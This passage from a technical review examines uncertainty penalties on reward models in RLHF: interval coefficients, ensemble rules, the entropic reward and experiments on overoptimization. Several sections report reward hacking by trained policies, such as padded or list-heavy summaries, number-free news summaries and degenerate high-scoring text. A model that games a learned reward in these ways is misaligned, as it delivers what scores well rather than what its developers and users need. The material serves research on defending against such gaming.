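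Pan and colleagues tested UARM on ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and harm from three public datasets, setting aside 20% of the training data for calibration. They ranked the test responses by interval width, kept the half with the narrowest intervals, and computed R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
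|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no error bars | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM had the highest score on each dataset. But every method made its own predictions and chose its own half of the responses, so the scores reflect both how well a method predicts and how well it selects easy responses. Pan and colleagues don't report measured coverage, although they had the test ratings and could have counted how many fell inside the intervals.

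UARM also uses the intervals in GRPO. GRPO normally computes a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all the responses to the same prompt from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. UARM divides by √V instead, where V is the variance of the true rewards within that group. It then multiplies the result by V/(V + N_i), where N_i is the noise variance for response i, so that uncertain responses have less influence on training. This weight moves both positive and negative advantages closer to zero, whereas a pessimistic penalty lowers the reward of an uncertain response.

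The formula for N_i appears to be wrong. For a Gaussian, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so the standard deviation is half the interval's length divided by 1.645. Pan and colleagues divide the full length, which doubles the standard deviation and makes the variance N_i four times too large. They then estimate V by subtracting the average N_i from the observed variance of the rewards. If the observed variance is 1 and the true noise variance is 0.3, V should be 0.7. Their formula subtracts 1.2 instead, resets the negative result to almost zero, and effectively discards the group.

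The paper's own example shows another limitation. In a group of four responses with an average score of 9, a bloated answer scores 20 and a concise, helpful one scores 8. The wide interval on the bloated answer reduces its influence to almost nothing, but the method still subtracts the ordinary average, which includes the 20. The helpful answer therefore remains below average, and training still makes it less likely. Without the bloated answer, the average would be 5.3, and the helpful answer would be above it.

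None of this has been tested experimentally. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but they report no policy trained with GRPO and leave broader evaluation of online training to future work. They also acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the distribution of responses changes severely during policy optimization. The policy learns to write responses that score well, so its responses are not exchangeable with the held-out ones, which come from a fixed dataset.

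### The response with the highest score

Picking the response with the highest score breaks exchangeability, even if the policy never writes anything unusual. If 100 responses are equally good and each score has an independent standard normal error, the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 around any particular score contains the true reward 95% of the time.

The highest score belongs to the response with the largest error. Its interval lies entirely above the true reward whenever at least one of the 100 errors exceeds 1.96. A single error stays below 1.96 with probability 0.975, so the probability that the winner's interval misses is

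1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 0.92.

Restoring 95% coverage for the winner requires a new limit c that all 100 errors stay below with probability 0.95. This means Φ(c) = 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.9995, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so c ≈ 3.3.

| Responses n | Average error of the winner | Winner's ±1.96 interval misses | Coefficient for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1.96 |
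| 10 | 1.5 | 22% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | nearly 100% | 3.9 |

Pessimism does not help here, because subtracting the same width from every candidate's estimated reward leaves the ranking unchanged. The error bars need the larger coefficients in the last column to cover the true rewards of all candidates at once.

Real responses differ in quality, which weakens the effect because the winner's high score partly reflects a higher true reward. If the true rewards vary as much as the errors do, the winner's interval misses its true reward about 40% of the time. Errors on different responses to the same prompt also tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 and the responses are again equally good, the miss rate falls to about 11%. But most of the error is then shared by all the candidates and cancels when they are compared. For the difference between the winner and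 the average candidate, the errors and a correctly computed interval width shrink by the same factor, so the miss rate returns to about 92%.

The effect applies to any coverage figure that comes from ordinary test pairs. This includes the simulation by Liu and colleagues, who checked coverage on four responses fixed in advance and then used 95% intervals to choose among as many as 128 candidates. A larger coefficient corrects for chance error in this calculation, where the errors are independent and the widths are right, but it cannot make up for a width that is far too small on the kind of response the optimizer tends to select.

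For best-of-n sampling, conformal calibration could deal with both problems. The developer would run the selection on held-out prompts and collect ratings for only the winning responses. The winner for a new prompt is exchangeable with these as long as the prompt comes from the same distribution and the language model, reward model and n stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the language model at every update, so the ratings would soon be for outputs of an outdated policy.

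## The multiplier on the width: theoretical radii and tuned coefficients

Correcting for choosing the best of 1,000 responses raises the coefficient c from 1.96 to 3.9. The coefficients in proofs can be thousands of times larger than that, while practitioners often use values below 1.

### The radius in numbers

In the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues, the matrix is an average over the M comparisons. Using the sum A = z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_M z_Mᵀ instead moves M out of the coefficient and into the width, u = √(zᵀA⁻¹z). Without the small regularization term, the coefficient is then

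c = C · √(d + log(1/δ)) · (2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where R is the largest possible difference between two rewards. Take d = 4,096 features, a failure probability of δ = 0.05 and R = 5, and set the unspecified constant C to 1. The square root is 64, the bracket is 150, and c is about 9,600.

If the two options in each of n comparisons differ by one unit of a single feature, and no other comparisons involve that feature, its width u is 1/√n. The error bar c·u is wider than 5 for the first 3.7 million comparisons, so until then it adds nothing to the assumption that no two rewards differ by more than 5. It shrinks to 1 only after about 93 million comparisons.

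The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* omits the weights w from the Hessian, so it uses the same matrix plus a prior term. Its coefficient is 0.5, about 19,000 times smaller. The following table shows the steps from one value to the other.

| Assumption | Coefficient on u |
|---|---|
| Every comparison could be as lopsided as R allows | 9,600 |
| All votes are evenly divided, so the curvature is 1/4 | 260 |
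| The noise in a vote has variance 1/4, where C = 1 allows for 1 | 130 |
| The interval covers one difference, chosen in advance | 3.9 |
| *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head | 0.5 |

The first step removes the exponential factor. The proof must cover a dataset in which every pair has a reward difference of 5, where 99.3% of raters agree. Real annotators agree much less often, so the true curvature is usually far closer to 1/4 than to 1/150.

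The step from 130 to 3.9 gives up protection against the optimizer. The larger number covers all 4,096 directions of feature space at once, including whichever one the policy ends up exploiting. But 4,096 may overstate how many directions matter. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold. A standard measure of the effective dimension is

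Σ s_j/(s_j + α),

where s_j is the sum of squared feature differences along the j-th principal direction of the data and α is the prior precision. Suppose 100 directions have s = 10,000, the other 3,996 have s = 0.1, and α = 10. The effective dimension is then about 140, and its square root is 12 instead of 64. The price is a larger regularization term, because the proof now relies on the prior in the directions that the data hardly cover.

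None of these arguments justifies reducing the multiplier from 3.9 to 0.5. When votes are evenly divided, the posterior standard deviation is 2u, so 0.5u is a quarter of a standard deviation. An interval that narrow contains the true value about 20% of the time, even if the Gaussian posterior is exactly right. In a direction without data, it contains the true value 38% of the time. However, *RewardUQ* adds the widths of both responses when it bounds a comparison, which makes those bounds wider than this calculation implies. It sets c = 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and gives no value for the LoRA ensemble.

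### Sharper sets for votes

The factor e^R appears because the proof applies one worst-case curvature to every comparison. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) avoids this for an agent that repeatedly picks an action and observes a yes-or-no outcome. Earlier bounds on the agent's regret over T rounds grew as κ√T, where κ corresponds to the factor 150 above. The paper's bound grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and κ remains only in a second-order term.

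Their analysis uses the weighted Hessian H(θ) = Σ w_i z_i z_iᵀ, where w_i = σ'(θ·z_i), in place of A. The argument has two steps, which *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (2024) also uses. Let z_i now be the first response's features minus the second's, let v_i be 1 if the rater picks the first, and let p_i be the true probability of that. Define g(θ) = Σ σ(θ·z_i)z_i. At the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, so g(θ̂) = Σ v_i z_i. With θ* for the true weights,

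g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = Σ (v_i − p_i)z_i.

The right-hand side is pure noise. Vote i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is the weight that H(θ*) gives to comparison i. The noise, measured with H(θ*), therefore has variance 1 in every direction and a length of about √d, however lopsided the votes are.

The second step turns this gap in predictions into a gap in weights. The logistic function is self-concordant, which here means that its slope changes by at most a factor of e^h when the reward difference moves by h. Averaging the slope along the path from θ* to θ̂ costs only a factor of 1 + h:

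√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ (1 + h) · √d, roughly,

where h is the largest gap between a fitted and a true reward difference in the data. If the fit is already close, c is about 64. In the worst case for R = 5, the fit puts a difference at +5 when the truth is −5, so h = 10 and c is about 700.

The exponential factor is now part of the width. If every comparison in the data had a true difference of 5, the weighted width would be 12 times the unweighted one, but it is only twice as large when votes are evenly divided. The error bar therefore grows where the votes are actually lopsided, and a developer with informative comparisons doesn't have to use a worst-case error bar. For a feature with evenly divided votes and h near zero, the error bar shrinks to 1 after about 16,000 comparisons instead of 93 million.

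H(θ*) depends on the unknown true weights, so a developer using the set has to substitute the fitted ones, which widens the set by another factor. *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* uses an unregularized fit and needs the data to cover every direction, so its agent starts with a warm-up phase of forced exploration. A fixed preference dataset with 4,096 features may not have that coverage.

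Lee, Yun and Jun (2023), in *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, reduced the dependence on the bound on the weight vector's length. They build a confidence set using the fact that a good online prediction algorithm exists, without having to run it. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose some algorithm predicts each vote before seeing it, and its total log loss is at most ρ above that of the best fixed weights. By the Markov argument behind the likelihood sets of Zhan and colleagues, the true weights' loss is at most log(1/δ) above the algorithm's, except with probability δ. The true weights' log-likelihood is then within ρ + log(1/δ) of the maximum. The confidence set consists of all weights that meet this condition, and it is convex.

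### Three rules for ensembles

Developers who use ensembles rarely start from a confidence set. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward. Mean optimization uses the average, worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λu², where u² is the variance across members. Suppose five members give response A scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, while four of them give response B a 4 and the fifth gives it −1. B gets the higher reward under mean optimization (3 against 2), and A gets the higher reward under worst-case optimization (1.8 against −1). Under uncertainty-weighted optimization, A gets the higher reward only if λ is above about 0.25.

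| Rule | A | B | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Minimum | 1.8 | −1.0 | A |
| Mean − 0.5u² | 1.99 | 1.0 | A |

The number of ensemble members, K, acts as a hyperparameter when the minimum score is used, although Coste and colleagues count having no hyperparameters to tune as a major advantage of the minimum. If members' scores are Gaussian, the lowest of three lies on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54, so choosing K amounts to choosing the coefficient c. Matching the coefficient of 3.3 that covers the best of 100 equally good responses would take more than a thousand members.

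The variance rule also differs from a confidence bound in that its implied coefficient grows with the width. Its penalty can be written as (λu)·u, so the coefficient is c = λu. At λ = 0.5, this is 0.07 for A and 1 for B. The penalty is therefore very small when members nearly agree and large when they strongly disagree.

### The entropic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They start from a distribution p over the reward of a response, such as the spread of an ensemble, and let an imaginary adversary replace p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays for the change through a KL penalty, so the pessimistic reward is the minimum over Q of

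E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p).

Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting it into the expression above gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which economists call the entropic risk measure. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is Gaussian, the result is exactly the mean minus u²/(2β). The variance rule is therefore the Gaussian case, with λ = 1/(2β).

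For response B, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the exact formula and the Gaussian version behave as follows.

| β | Entropic reward of B | Mean − u²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −17 |
| 0.01 | −0.98 | −197 |

The exact formula never drops below the lowest member's score, but the Gaussian version falls far below it. Hahami and colleagues point this out and note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members gives poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With few members, the exact formula is too high on average, because the ensemble often contains no example of the worst cases.

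They propose setting λ = 1/(2β) with the β already used in the policy's KL penalty, which would remove a hyperparameter. One clear advantage is that λ scales correctly with the reward. If a reward model's scores all double, β must double to leave the policy unchanged, so λ halves.

But one coefficient limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, while the other controls how much the reward is distrusted. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ and say they set them equal for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient is m times the policy's, then λ = 1/(2mβ), and there is again a free hyperparameter, m.

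Coste and colleagues combined λ = 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. With λ = 50, response A would lose 1 point and response B 200. The formula would need m = 100 to give λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuned values of λ may compensate for miscalibration, and they warn that calibration becomes essential once λ comes from theory. For example, if an ensemble's spread is a third of what it should be, the variance penalty is a ninth of what it should be. Their paper contains no experiments, so nobody knows whether policies trained with the theoretical value perform well.

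The formula also doesn't justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues instead treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and average over p, which gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. For a Gaussian this is the mean plus u²/(2β), so uncertainty becomes a bonus. A developer who maximizes expected reward under the posterior should use the mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. The penalty comes entirely from assuming an adversary. That assumption may be reasonable when an optimizer is searching for errors, but a calibrated posterior alone doesn't imply it.

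### Coefficients in published experiments

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) has a coefficient in its theorem that is missing from its experiment. The paper treats each estimated reward as the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance, and proves that subtracting c times the policy's width gives a lower bound on the best achievable improvement. As printed, the theorem holds with a probability that falls toward zero as c grows, which can't be right because a larger penalty can only make a lower bound more likely to hold. With N prompt-response pairs, the proof needs c to be slightly above √N, the typical length of a vector of N independent standard Gaussian errors. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, c is about 1,000.

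In place of such a c, the experiments multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward across ten reward models, so that the policy moves less toward uncertain responses. Banerjee and Gopalan state that the best policy under this constraint is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(βu²)). This formula omits a constant that must be subtracted from r to make the probabilities sum to one, and the omission matters because u² varies between responses. Take two equally probable responses with equal rewards and variances of 1 and 4, and let β = 1. The printed formula favors the more certain response by about 2 to 1 if both rewards are 1, but favors the less certain one by the same ratio if both are −1, although comparison data cannot distinguish the two cases. The correct solution gives the more certain response a probability of 74% in both cases.

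| Source | Rule | Coefficient | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Mean − λu² | λ = 0.5, and 0.1 in one PPO comparison | Search over λ, judged by gold reward |
| *RewardUQ*, head ensemble and dropout | r ± c·u | c = 2 | Set by hand |
| *RewardUQ*, Bayesian linear head | r ± c·u | c = 0.5 | Set by hand |
| Liu and colleagues | r − c·u | c = 1.96 | Gaussian quantile for 95% coverage |
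| Banerjee and Gopalan | KL penalty weighted by u² | No separate c | Theorem leaves c open |
| Hahami and colleagues | Mean − λu² | λ = 1/(2β) | Derivation, no experiments |

Coste and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best under the gold reward model. In their main PPO comparison, they also gave each method the KL coefficient with the best final performance, again measured by the gold reward model. The theory requires setting c from the preference comparisons alone, before anyone knows how the resulting policy performs. Tuning on the gold reward therefore shows what a penalty can achieve once the right coefficient is known.

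A developer without a gold model could tune on human judgments of the optimized policies, but this is expensive. Each value of λ needs its own policy, and distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 58% win rate takes about 5,000 human comparisons per policy.

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well in their setup, and suggest that tuning may be unnecessary. But this means that policy performance provides little information about which coefficient would give correct coverage. If λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 lead to equally good policies, the result cannot show which value describes the reward model's errors.

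### What a tuned coefficient absorbs

A tuned coefficient corrects for several things at once, starting with the scale of the rewards. Suppose one response has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.02. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from the mean gives scores of 2.5 and 1.99. If a different training run multiplies every reward by ten, the means become 30 and 20 and the variances 100 and 2, so the scores become −20 and 19 and the second response now ranks first. The coefficient c avoids this problem because r and u scale by the same factor.

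Label noise changes the scale too. When an experimenter flips a quarter of the labels, a perfectly calibrated reward model never predicts a difference larger than log 3 ≈ 1.1, because no recorded choice has a probability above 75%. This limit doesn't apply to clean labels that always favor the higher gold score, so the same λ produces a different amount of caution there.

Tuning the coefficient c can also correct a width that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If an ensemble's spread is consistently a fifth of the typical error, multiplying c by five corrects it. No multiplier can correct a spread that is accurate for some responses and far too small for others. *RewardUQ*'s linear head may also have an uneven error. Its printed training loss averages over the comparisons before adding the penalty on the weights, while its printed Hessian sums over them. With 62,000 comparisons and a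 penalty coefficient of 0.01, training behaves as if α were 620, but the Hessian uses α = 0.01. If the code follows these formulas, the width in an untested direction is 10 instead of the 0.04 implied by the prior used in training, while widths in well-covered directions hardly change.

Finally, the uncertainty penalty overlaps with the KL penalty, since both discourage the policy from leaving the region where the reward model has data. If the variance u² were proportional to log[π/π_ref], with slope k, subtracting λu² would have the same effect as raising β by λk. An experiment could then find the best value of β + λk, but not of β or λ separately. In practice the overlap is only partial, but a λ tuned at one value of β may still be wrong at another.

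### What remains of the guarantee

The pessimism guarantee holds for any c with |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c·u(π) at every policy π. The smallest such c is the largest ratio of error to width over all policies, including strange ones that an optimizer might find. Tuning only compares the performance of a handful of policies. It doesn't establish that the ratio is at most c for other policies, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a tuned coefficient.

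Subtracting λu² weakens the guarantee even if some valid c exists. For any width,

c·u ≤ λu² + c²/(4λ),

because the difference between the two sides is the square of √λ·u − c/(2√λ). Repeating the earlier three-line proof with this inequality shows that the policy loses at most

c·u(π*) + λu(π*)² + c²/(4λ)

compared with a good policy π*. The last term does not shrink as data accumulate. With c = 2 and λ = 0.5 it is 2 reward points, even when u(π*) is zero. Errors are roughly proportional to u, so when u is small a penalty proportional to u² is too weak to cover them. Setting λ = c/(2u(π*)) restores the original bound of 2c·u(π*), but this λ must grow as the widths shrink. Quadrupling the data halves a typical width, so λ should double. A value tuned on a small dataset is then too low for a larger one.

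Human evaluation can provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the error bars. Suppose a developer trains ten policies with different coefficients and collects 5,000 fresh comparisons for each against a fixed reference. By Hoeffding's inequality, all ten measured win rates are within 2.5 percentage points of the true ones with probability at least 95%. When they are, the policy with the highest measured rate has a true rate within 5 points of the best of the ten. All ten could still be bad, and the guarantee doesn't cover policies that the developer didn't train.

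### Approximate posteriors and inflation

Thompson sampling has no explicit coefficient, but the spread of the distribution it draws from plays the same role. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) showed in *Thompson Sampling and Approximate Inference* that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly with the number of rounds.

For example, suppose one action always pays 0.6, and another has a 1% posterior probability of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. Exact Thompson sampling tries the second action in about one round in a hundred, and one try reveals what it pays, so the expected total loss is about 1 however long the agent runs. If an approximation rounds the 1% down to zero, its KL divergence from the posterior is only 0.01, but the agent never tries the second action and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The expected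 loss is then 0.004 per round, or 40 over 10,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing. An ensemble in which no member prefers the untried action makes the same kind of error.

An approximation can also cause too much exploration. If the posterior has concentrated on the best action but the approximation always keeps 1% probability on a worse one, the agent picks the worse action in 1% of rounds forever. The KL divergence is again 0.01, this time measured from the posterior to the approximation.

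Phan and colleagues found that a small amount of forced exploration can repair the first kind of failure, even when the approximation error is large, but not the second. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Approximate Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, later obtained optimal regret with a sampling method whose error shrinks as fast as the posterior narrows. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error*, replaced random draws with an upper quantile of the approximate posterior. For actions with yes-or-no rewards, they proved that regret grows only logarithmically if two measures of the error both stay bounded, and that bounding one is not enough. None of these results shows that the error of a reward-model ensemble is bounded in this way.

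Even an exact posterior can be too narrow for a frequentist guarantee. In a linear model with d features, the true weights typically lie about √d posterior standard deviations from the center, counting all directions together. All of that error may lie along the one combination of weights that determines how the best action compares with the others. A posterior draw varies by only about one standard deviation along that combination, so it would almost never give the best action a high enough estimated reward. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2013) therefore multiplies the posterior's standard deviation by a factor of order √d. The inflated draws explore more than necessary in ordinary cases, which multiplies the regret bound by another factor of √d.

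Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, constructed problems in which Thompson sampling without the inflation has linear regret, so the inflation is not just a weakness of the proof. They also proposed choosing the inflation from the observed data, which recovers the better rate under additional conditions. The Bayesian guarantee of Russo and Van Roy needs no inflation because these bad cases are rare under the prior. For a linear head with 4,096 features, the choice between the two guarantees changes the spread of the draws by a factor of about 64.

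## Experiments with penalties against overoptimization

Penalizing disagreement between reward models comes without a guarantee, but in most published experiments, policies optimized against several reward models with this penalty did better than policies optimized against one. Much of the improvement comes from using several models, which averages out some of their errors, rather than from the penalty.

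### Gold-model experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran an early systematic test. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five members and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λu².

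The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, selecting by a single reward model or by the ensemble's mean eventually lowered the gold score, but the other two ensemble rules did not. At n = 12,500, all three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter flipped.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. If one policy scores 0.4 and another 0.7, the second is 75% better, but adding 1 to every score makes it only 21% better. Win rates don't depend on the zero point. With flipped labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, each of the three rules beat the single reward models about 58% of the time, by the gold model's scores.

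In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A policy trained on a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which lowered its gold score considerably. With flipped labels, the policy trained with the variance penalty and the small KL penalty beat the single-model policies 63% of the time. Ensemble-trained policies also remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

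The penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance across members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean reward alone, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1.

Ordinary validation would not have identified a robust reward model in advance. Of the five ensemble members, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. This is a practical reason to use all five.

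A high gold score did not mean answers were accurate. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policy trained on the lowest score gave a more varied answer but put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle. Coste and colleagues describe the answers from both cautious policies as strong.

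### Reward hacks that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts and between replies by a dialogue assistant. In a third task, they rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. For each task and model size they built 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs.

These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more in how they scored summaries that one of them had selected. When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members all come from one pretraining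 run, would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that models from other runs detect.

A pretraining ensemble takes one member from each pretraining run. The next table shows how often the response selected by the mean score of reward models with 3 billion parameters beat a response from the initial policy. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
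|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Under reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell as the learned reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and rarely with pretraining ensembles. The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and could share their mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more cases where further optimization made the responses worse.

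The researchers then looked for reward hacks, which are ways of raising the learned reward without improving the response. Besides the lists described earlier, they found that optimizing the ensemble's mean score doubled the length of Reddit summaries and roughly doubled the longest string of text shared with the original post. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.

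When the reward was factual consistency, the news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether they were optimized against the ensemble or any one of its members. A summary that leaves out the numbers can't get them wrong, so the reward models may have been scoring consistency correctly. If so, the fault was in the choice of reward, since a useful summary also has to be informative. Even a perfect confidence set for factual consistency would not prevent these omissions.

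The lists are a less clear case. Only three of the five individual reward models led to so many lists, so the other two may have rewarded them less. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these changes under the ensemble's mean, so a rule that penalizes disagreement might have produced fewer lists. All five reward models had the same effect on summary length, so the penalty has less disagreement to act on there. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes ensembles through the covariance among their members, but it does not claim that covariance, which describes typical responses, fully describes adversarial optimization, which searches for exceptional ones.

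### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Greater ensemble diversity can't explain the more favorable result, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which was the less effective kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

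The source of the labels probably matters more. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training data and evaluate the policies. Apart from the random flips, any pattern in the labels was a real pattern in the gold reward, so the reward models could only be wrong about how far it extended. Human comparisons can also contain patterns that people would reject in an extreme form, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. An independent judge like PaLM 2 can detect this problem, which a gold model with the same preference would miss.

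Optimization strength partly explains the results for PPO, but not for best-of-n. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues reached a KL divergence of 8.4 with n = 12,500, while Eisenstein and colleagues reached 3.2 with n = 64. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of β. They note that a policy halfway through training may score lower than the best policy at the same KL divergence, so a curve recorded during one training run can understate what the optimizer could achieve.

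The two groups also looked for different problems. Coste and colleagues count overoptimization only when the gold score falls, so a score that levels off doesn't qualify, even if every response has become a list. The judge's score rarely fell with Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles either, but the researchers found the remaining problems by examining the responses.

### Cheaper widths

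*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces full reward models with five low-rank adapters and subtracts c·u from their average score. Ordinary adapters disagreed too little to be useful, so the paper adds a term that rewards differences between the adapters' weight matrices. The method stacks the matrices and maximizes their nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, relative to the overall size of the weights. If two adapters each consist of one row of length 1, the nuclear norm is 1.41 when the rows are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular.

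The diversity term changed how the width grew during training, although different weights do not guarantee different errors. With ordinary adapters, the width rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, and after that it differed little between good responses and those of an over-optimized policy. With the diversity term, it increased gradually throughout training.

A serious weakness of the printed training loss is that it applies the Bradley-Terry likelihood to the average of the five scores, so the comparisons constrain only the average. Two members that predict score differences of 11 and −9 fit the data as well as two that both predict 1. With linear heads on a frozen backbone, every member would receive the same update, so comparisons would never reduce the disagreement between them. If the code follows this formula, the width may be a poor measure of how much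 preference data supports a reward.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and on dialogue with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabeled the training data. The dialogue experiment used human preferences, and its 3-billion-parameter gold model was smaller than the reward model but was trained on more data. In both tasks, the penalized policy reached a clearly higher gold score than a policy trained on one fully fine-tuned reward model. But the method also changed the form of the KL penalty, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty penalty.

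Ahmed and colleagues used the lowest score from three heads on a shared backbone. The policy and reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 passes of PPO, the policy trained on a single reward model eventually lost gold reward. The three-headed model prevented most of this decline and did about as well as three separate reward models. The researchers plotted the comparisons but gave no numerical effect sizes, and they did not train a policy on the mean of the heads.

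Their result seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that separate heads protect less well than adapters, which Yang and colleagues also report for best-of-n sampling. One possible reason is that Ahmed and colleagues trained the shared backbone along with the heads. They also used PPO, which can exploit a single reward model's errors more thoroughly than best-of-n sampling can.

Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to best-of-n sampling in nearly the same setting as Coste and colleagues, using a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter language model. They illustrate overoptimization with a policy trained far too long. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, it produced strings such as "ensure quality and quality", which the reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

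Subtracting the Laplace width reduced the decline in gold score at large n. Penalties based on the standard deviation and on the variance worked about equally well. An ordinary ensemble was much better than a single reward model, and adding Laplace widths to each member improved it further. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its main results cover only best-of-n.

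The formula for the combined ensemble treats the members' errors as independent, so five members with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.2. But the members all learned from the same votes, so their shared errors do not average out. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' predicted rewards. If half the members predict 5 and half predict −5, and each has a narrow Laplace width, the combined penalty is small. A larger coefficient could correct at most the first problem.

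### An adversary for the whole policy

AdvPO considers the average error over all the policy's responses. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute its width from one reward model's last-layer features. An adversary picks the reward weights, within an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, that are worst for the policy. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses. The adversary then lowers the policy's estimated advantage from θ̂·g to

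θ̂·g − c√(gᵀF⁻¹g),

where the matrix F summarizes the preference data.

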